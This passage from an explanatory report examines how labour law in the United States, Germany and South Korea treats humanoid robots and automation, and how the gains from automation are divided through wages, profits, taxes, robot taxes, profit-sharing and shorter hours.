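The disputes also can't show whether a clause on information or staffing holds once a robot can do the job, because few plants have had both humanoids and a strong union. BMW's plant in Spartanburg and Hyundai's in Georgia had no union in 2025, while Ulsan, where the union is strong, had no humanoids. The first good evidence may come from Hyundai's Korean plants, if the company deploys Atlas there, or from a German car plant with both humanoids and a works council.

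### American law on decisions and effects

American law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union over wages, hours and other terms of employment. Each side may raise other subjects, but a union can't lawfully strike to force a deal on them. Workers may therefore lawfully strike over the purchase of a robot only if it is one of the subjects the employer must bargain over.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a company dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained over the decision, because it had only replaced one group of workers with another, without investing capital or changing its basic operation. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result, added that the ruling imposed no duty to bargain over decisions such as investing in "labor-saving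 machinery".

*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) concerned a cleaning company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed 35 people. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to close that part of its business. An employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, while there was still something to negotiate. In a footnote, the Court left open how the test applies to automation.

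A retrofit looks like the investment that Stewart had in mind, because the firm spends capital and changes how it makes things. A humanoid is a harder case. Its makers promise that the station will not change, and a firm that rents one pays by the hour or month, much as it would pay a contractor. If a court took that promise literally, bringing in a humanoid would resemble the contracting out in *Fibreboard* more closely than installing a work cell does. The employer would reply that a robot is labour-saving machinery, whoever owns it, and that is probably the stronger argument on the existing precedents.

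The duty to bargain over effects gives workers limited protection. Once the two sides have negotiated in good faith and reached a deadlock, the employer may generally impose its last offer. Many contracts also reserve decisions about equipment to management, and most bar strikes on most subjects until the contract expires. The UAW could therefore file grievances over the cobots at Factory Zero, but a general strike over automation will probably have to wait until 2028.

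### German works councils

A German union such as IG Metall can strike only for aims that a collective agreement can regulate, and not over matters that a current agreement settles. A works council cannot strike, but the Works Constitution Act gives it other rights, some of which are directly relevant to robots.

An employer must tell the works council in good time about plans for new technical equipment, work processes and the use of AI, and discuss their effects on staff. The council cannot stop a purchase by objecting, but the employer needs its agreement to introduce technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides. A humanoid such as AEON, which BMW is testing in Leipzig, uses cameras to find its way among people, so the council can insist on rules about what the robot records and who sees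 it.

Although that right concerns surveillance, it gives an employer in a hurry a reason to settle other questions, such as transfers, at the same time. The council can also demand training when new equipment makes employees' skills insufficient. If a firm with more than 20 employees makes a major change to its production methods that could harm a substantial part of its staff, it must try to agree with the council on how to carry it out. The council can force a social plan, which typically provides severance pay, retraining or help with moving to other work.

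Korean, American and German law all leave most of the decision to introduce robots to the employer but give workers a say over the consequences. They differ in timing and in what happens when talks fail. German workers' rights begin during planning and can lead to a binding decision, whereas an American employer can usually go ahead after a deadlock. The German rules fit the finding of Findeisen and colleagues that works councils protected existing production workers without clearly slowing the adoption of robots.

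### Running robots during a strike

Labour law has detailed rules about people who take over strikers' work, and few or none about machines that do.

| Country | People who may do strikers' work | Robots the firm already has |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Existing staff of the business, but no outside hires or contractors in most industries | No specific rule |
| United States | Outside hires, permanently if the strike is about pay | No specific rule |
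| Germany | Willing staff and outside hires, but not agency workers | No specific rule |

Korean strikers have the strongest protection against replacement by people, so robots could change their position most. A fixed arm keeps doing its usual job during a strike, but a company could presumably move humanoids to the strikers' stations. A robot that works alone would not count as one of the outside workers whom Korean law bars from replacing strikers, but remote operators from another company may.

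The US Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that an employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay. Replaced strikers keep a claim to the next suitable vacancy, but if the employer installs a robot instead of hiring a person, the job may never become vacant again. Buying the robot to punish strikers would be illegal, but an employer with a genuine business reason would have a good defence. Workers who strike because the employer broke labour law have a right to their jobs back, so unions have a reason to look for a violation, such as a refusal to bargain over the robots' effects.

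A union can negotiate contract limits on the use of robots during a strike, even where the law sets none. A clause could keep robots to their usual tasks during a strike, or forbid managers from moving them to stations where people normally work. The employer would give up nothing until a dispute began, so the clause may be easier to win before the robots arrive than after the plant depends on them.

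## Who receives the gains from automation

When a robot does an hour of work for less than a worker costs, the firm that bought it might not keep all the savings. The robot's maker can take some by charging more. The firm's customers may get some through lower prices, and the remaining workers may win some as higher pay. The state taxes part of any savings that become profit or wages.

### Dividing a $20 saving

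In an illustrative case, a worker costs $45 an hour, and a robot that does the same work costs its maker $25 an hour to build and run, including a normal return on the maker's investment. Each hour of work moved from the worker to the robot then saves $20.

Competition among robot makers determines how much of the saving reaches the factory. If several makers offer equally good robots, they undercut one another until the rent is close to $25. A maker with the only robot that can do the job could charge almost $45. The table assumes that a maker with little competition charges $35 and so takes $10 of the saving.

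Competition among factories determines how much of the gain goes to buyers. If rivals use the same robots, prices fall until buyers receive all the gains that the robot maker doesn't take. A factory without close rivals cuts its price less. A monopolist passes on half of a cost reduction if demand is linear. The table assumes that the factory and its remaining workers split the other half equally. The state takes 20 per cent of profits and 30 per cent of extra pay.

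| Who faces strong competition | Robot maker | Factory's owners | Remaining workers | Buyers | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and factories | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $0 |
| Makers only | $0 | $4.00 | $3.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| Factories only | $8.00 | $0 | $0 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Neither | $8.00 | $2.00 | $1.75 | $5.00 | $3.25 |

Workers can bargain for a share only where the factory has extra profit, so even a strong union may get nothing in a highly competitive industry. The table also omits the worker who used to do the job. If that worker moves from a job that costs the employer $45 an hour to one that costs $30, their pay and benefits fall by $15 an hour. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the state loses $4.50 an hour, which is more than it gains in any row of the table.

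Robot makers currently seem to keep a large share of the gains. Unitree's gross margin is roughly 60 per cent, although the company has to pay for research out of it. In the United States, the FCC's refusal to authorise new foreign models limits competition and should leave American makers with a larger share of the saving. Factories that adopt robots early can keep more of the saving until their rivals catch up.

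### When wages rise although the labour share falls

The labour share is the part of income or value added that workers receive. In American private business outside farming it fell from 63 per cent in 1980 to 56 per cent in 2017, according to Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*. A lower share does not have to mean lower pay, because

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour worked

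If labour's share of output falls from 60 to 55 per cent, output per hour has to rise by just over 9 per cent to keep hourly wages level.

Economists often analyse who gains from automation with a task model, in which making a product takes many tasks and automation moves some of them from people to machines. Moving a task lowers the labour share. It also lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for people in the remaining tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model for the European Union and assumes that a machine initially does each newly automated task for 20 per cent less than a worker.

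In a simplified version of their model with a single industry, machines do 40 per cent of the tasks and then take over another 5 per cent. If investors supply all the extra machines at an unchanged price, output per hour rises by about 11 per cent and wages by 2 per cent. Machine owners can't charge more because others would then build more machines, so competition passes the saving on to workers.

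If the stock of machines is fixed, firms have to spread the same machines over more tasks. Output per hour then rises by only 0.6 per cent, and wages fall by almost 8 per cent. In that case wages rise only if a machine costs less than about a fifth as much as a worker for the same task. The humanoid in the worked example costs $28 an hour against a worker's $45, which is well above that threshold.

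### Evidence that the gains went to a few

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The later estimate of 52 per cent, which includes lost rents, is in the same range. Both estimates compare groups of workers, so they can't show whether automation raised or lowered the average wage. Between 1980 and 2017, median real wages rose by 16 per cent while output per person doubled, and the real wages of men with only a high school diploma fell by 6 per cent.

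Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, consider the owners of capital as well. In the usual model of growth, households supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged long-run return. Moll and colleagues add a yearly chance, p, that a household loses or uses up its fortune, for instance because it passes nothing on to the next generation. Savings then can't keep pace with demand unless the return rises:

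return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × net capital share

The discount rate measures how impatient households are, σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and the net capital share is the part of income that capital owners receive after depreciation. If fortunes are dissipated at a rate p of 4 per cent a year and σ is 2, a rise in the net capital share from 20 to 25 per cent widens the gap between the return on wealth and the discount rate from 1.6 to 2 percentage points. Fortunes that survive then grow faster, which makes wealth more concentrated. Because owners receive part of the productivity gain as a higher return, less is left for wages, and the wages of displaced workers can fall permanently.

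Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' whole portfolios rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, although interest on government bonds has declined since 1980. They argue that the portfolio return matters more. Their model, applied to the automation of routine jobs, reproduces about 75 per cent of the measured increase in inequality at the top. The income of a household at the threshold of the richest 0.1 per cent goes from 3.5 to 4.5 times that of a household at the threshold of the richest 1 per cent.

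This is probably an upper estimate for automation, because Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to match the decline in the labour share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Matthew Rognlie's earlier finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and from mark-ups, meaning prices above cost. Robots have little to do with rising house prices, but they could add to mark-ups if one or two makers dominated the market.

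### The case for broad gains

Caselli and Manning (2017) argue in *Robot Arithmetic* that technology normally raises the average wage, whatever form it takes. Their argument is simplest in an economy that makes one good. Workers receive what remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital. Better technology produces more from the same inputs. Firms may then buy more machines, but in a competitive market they pay as much for these machines as the machines add to output, so workers lose nothing. If the interest rate does not change, the whole gain goes to labour.

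In an economy with many goods, the average wage still rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper, and humanoids fit this pattern, since their production cost fell by 40 per cent in about a year. An owner of old robots can't keep charging high rents when a customer can buy a cheaper new one. Caselli and Manning also prove that at least one kind of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, every kind gains, because pay differences stay the same and all wages rise together.

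Caselli and Manning acknowledge that wages can fall if technology raises mark-ups, if a scarce input such as a rare earth metal captures the gain, or if the interest rate rises. Moll and colleagues describe the case in which the interest rate rises. The two sides differ mainly over whether savers will finance ever more machines without a higher return. Caselli and Manning also compare economies only after they have adjusted, so their results are of little help in judging the effect on a 55-year-old welder who loses a job this year.

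In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik argue that the labour share is already too high to maximise wages. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the share is above that level, automation raises wages because it increases output by more than it cuts labour's share. They estimate that the share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and the eleven other rich countries they studied. They also estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the American labour share raises average wages by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share produced about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

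The proof is sound, but the estimates are much less reliable. They imply that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises output by 3.4 per cent even with no extra capital. In the task model above, a fall eight times as large raised output by only 0.6 per cent with the number of machines fixed.

The choice of units accounts for some of the difference. In the simplest case, Autor and Kausik's formula for the effect is 1 minus the product of the labour share and the logarithm of capital per hour worked. A negative result means that wages rise when the labour share falls. A labour share of 60 per cent and capital of $280 per hour give −2.4. Writing the same capital as 0.28 thousand dollars gives +1.8, which means that a falling share lowers wages. A real effect can't depend on the unit, so the calculation needs separate evidence on how much better machines are than people at the tasks they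 take over. The pooled studies of robots, which found a small productivity boost at best, suggest a smaller wage gain.

Autor and Kausik accept that some workers can lose even when the average wage rises, and that a fall in labour's share of income lowers wages if market power causes it. Caselli and Manning give the best reason among the rival accounts to expect broad gains over decades, provided robot makers compete with one another.

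### If robots could do any manual job

All these results change if robots become near-perfect substitutes for manual workers and makers can build any number of them. While robots are scarce, an owner can rent one out for nearly what a worker costs, so wages don't fall much. Once robots are plentiful, the cost of renting one caps the wage, as Figure predicts. If a robot cost $28 an hour, pay and benefits for manual work would fall from $45 to $28, then keep falling as robots got cheaper. At the $2 an hour that Roland Berger projects for 2035, few people would take the job, and minimum wage laws in most rich countries would prohibit such low pay.

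Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long-run limit, in which machines can do all valuable work and their capacity grows without end. A worker is then worth what it would cost to reproduce the work by machine. Wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy. If a robot hour and a human hour are worth the same, labour's share of manual income is

human hours / (human hours + robot hours)

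If robot and human work are paid at the same hourly rate, workers receive half of the total income from that work when robots work one hour for each human hour. Their share falls to 1 per cent when robots work 99 hours for each human hour, even if nobody's wage has fallen.

Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before such machines existed, because the economy would be so much more productive. That average includes people whose skills are costly to copy. A manual worker could also gain if robots lowered the prices of goods faster than they lowered pay. But robots cannot produce more land in cities, and the owners of whatever stays scarce would receive a growing share of income.

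*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI-driven equipment raises wages unless it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Most of those estimates do not describe humanoid robots, because they are based on machines that did some tasks and left others to people, whereas makers of humanoids are trying to build a machine that can do every task.

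Robots will not be plentiful for some time. Factories worldwide might receive roughly 66,000 humanoids in 2030. Running across three shifts, these would do the work of about 100,000 people, too few to determine wages across a whole country. A single employer could have enough robots to affect its own workers' wages much earlier, since it needs only enough for its own stations.

### What happens to public budgets

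Governments collect more tax when the economy grows, but most tax labour more heavily than capital. If the tax rate on labour is 20 percentage points higher than on capital, a five-point fall in the labour share costs the state 1 per cent of value added. Bastani and colleagues find a loss of about this size. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output in the EU rises by 12 per cent, yet government deficits grow by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services expand to meet demand.

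Most of the deficit comes from the shift towards lightly taxed capital. Schools and hospitals depend on people, so they become relatively more expensive as wages rise, but this adds less than 0.1 point to the deficit. If governments keep the real quantity of services fixed, deficits fall by 1.5 points instead. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without straining budgets, but people would want 11.3 per cent more.

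The results are worse for a country that does not own its machines. If foreign investors supply all the extra capital, deficits grow even when services stay fixed, because part of the income leaves the country. This would apply to a European plant that rents American or Chinese humanoids.

### Taxing labour and equipment more evenly

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the effective tax rate on American labour is 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Firms can deduct both wages and the cost of machines from profits, but workers and employers also pay income and payroll taxes on wages, which explains much of the gap.

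When labour is taxed more heavily than robots, a firm can profit from automating a task even if society gains nothing. Suppose a worker costs $45, of which $13.50 is tax, and a robot costs $44 with almost no tax. The firm saves $1 by buying the robot, but the state loses $13.50 unless the worker finds another job. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best American tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption, because the extra workers would give up free time.

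If Congress left existing taxes alone, the next best policy in their model would be a 10 per cent tax on automation, which would stop firms from automating a task unless that cut its cost by more than about 10 per cent. On three shifts, the humanoid in the worked example would save much more than that, but at the price Agility charges for Digit, the saving would fall just short.

ITIF (2020) rejects this argument, which MIT's Work of the Future project had also published. It disputes the argument's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and expects higher taxes on machinery to slow wage growth significantly. The Tax Foundation objects in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that the argument overlooks the productive work people do once a machine frees them. That objection is strongest where other jobs are plentiful. Evidence from German regions, where new service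 jobs replaced lost factory jobs, supports it better than evidence from American regions.

American law has since moved the other way. The tax act of July 2025 permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, a rule from the 2017 reform that Congress had been phasing out. For a $150,000 humanoid and a 21 per cent corporate tax, the immediate deduction is worth $31,500, compared with about $23,900 if it were spread evenly over five years and discounted at 10 per cent a year. The same act lets workers deduct some overtime pay, but only until the end of 2028.

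### Robot taxes

Bill Gates proposed taxing robots in 2017 to replace the revenue from lost jobs. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find no need for this in their model, because automation raises output and total tax revenue. They argue for a tax because it protects the pay of routine workers who chose an occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer switch. A government can't tell from a tax return whether someone does routine work, so it can't help these workers directly, but a robot tax raises their wages relative to other workers'.

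Younger people can still choose a different occupation, and a lasting robot tax would weaken their reason to do so. Rebelo and colleagues therefore set the tax at 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the second decade and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then falls to zero as the older workers retire.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) gives a formula for the best tax on robots. The formula relies mainly on an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of pay, and it avoids detailed assumptions about how robots and people work together. In the 2022 draft it gave a tax of 3.8 to 6.4 per cent of a robot's value, but the published range is 1 to 3.7 per cent, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. The result is therefore sensitive to the estimates used. The paper also shows that the best tax may fall as robots improve, even while inequality grows.

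*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds that taxing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers often need years to find a comparable job and can't borrow against their later earnings, so they have to cut their spending sharply at first. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax in the model starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to zero by year 25. It slows automation, so half of the transition takes 22 years instead of 16.

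Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a tax on automation would give displaced workers a gain equivalent to 0.8 per cent of consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 per cent and later generations 0.08 per cent. They consider the tax cheaper for the public budget because helping displaced workers as much without it would mean paying each of them about $20,000 on average.

Taxes of this size would hardly affect a firm's decision to buy a good humanoid and would matter only for robots that are barely profitable. A 5 per cent tax adds $7,500 to the price of the $150,000 robot, or about 65 cents to its $28 cost per human-equivalent hour. A tax on humanoids alone would also push firms towards work cells and software, which replace workers too. A carmaker with plants in several countries could put its robots where there is no tax.

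Few governments have raised taxes on automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. In October 2025 a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a robot tax on large American companies, along with profit-sharing and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. Congress has not passed any of the report's proposals.

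### Profit-sharing

Profit-sharing avoids part of the hold-up problem because workers bear some of the robots' cost. If workers receive a fixed percentage of profit after that cost is deducted, and their base pay does not change, they bear the same percentage of the cost. If a robot raises daily profit by $50 after its cost, a firm that gives workers 30 per cent keeps $35, so it still gains from buying the robot.

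Profit sharing gives nothing to people who lose their jobs or whom the plant never hires. The remaining workers share in the gain from automation only if it raises the factory's profit. When robot makers face little competition but factories face a lot, the robot maker and the factory's customers take the whole $20, so profit sharing gives workers none of it. It also makes workers' income rise and fall with sales, for reasons unrelated to robots.

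France has required profit-sharing in larger firms for decades. Since January 2025, under a five-year trial, firms with 11 to 49 employees must also offer some form of it if they have been sufficiently profitable for three years. In Korea, Hyundai's union sought 30 per cent of net profit in 2026, but under the labour ministry's September guideline, workers can no longer lawfully strike over bonuses fixed as a percentage of profit, Korean newspapers reported.

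### Shorter hours at the same pay

Shorter hours spread the gain among everyone at a plant, but they are expensive. Suppose 100 people who cost $45 an hour go from 40 hours a week to 36 for the same weekly pay, and robots at $28 an hour cover the lost 400 hours. The wage bill stays at $180,000 a week and the robots add $11,200, so costs rise by about 6 per cent with no extra output. The firm can afford this only if it sells more, for instance by adding a robot night shift, or if workers forgo part of a future pay rise. Each human hour also now costs $50, which gives the firm more reason to replace workers with robots.

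Governments have mostly promoted shorter hours without linking them to robots. Spain's parliament rejected a bill in September 2025 that would have cut the legal week from 40 hours to 37.5 without loss of pay. South Korea's 2026 budget includes subsidies for firms that move to a four-and-a-half-day week and keep pay unchanged. Taxpayers therefore cover part of the cost of the shorter week, including those whose own employers have no robots.

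### Owning the robots

If more income goes to capital, people could keep their share by owning some of that capital. Few do at present, since, as Beraja and Zorzi note, the richest tenth of American households hold almost all company shares. A worker who loses a tenth of a $60,000 salary would need about $120,000 in savings, earning 5 per cent a year, to replace the lost $6,000.

Shares in a worker's own employer are a risky way to spread the gains from automation, because a worker whose plant failed would lose both job and savings. They also give workers none of the gains that go to robot makers or to buyers. A fund that owns shares in many companies, including foreign ones, would receive part of the profit wherever it arose. Autor and Kausik contrast Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund, with resource-rich countries where a few people control the wealth. But Norway's state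 had a claim on the oil from the start, whereas a state that wants a share of robots has to buy it or raise a tax to pay for it. Politicians might also use the fund to protect favoured companies.

Lee Jae-myung suggested in March 2025, three months before becoming South Korea's president, that if the country produced a company like Nvidia, the public might hold 30 per cent of it. Under a much smaller US scheme, created by the July 2025 tax act, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5 per cent a year, that deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turned 18.
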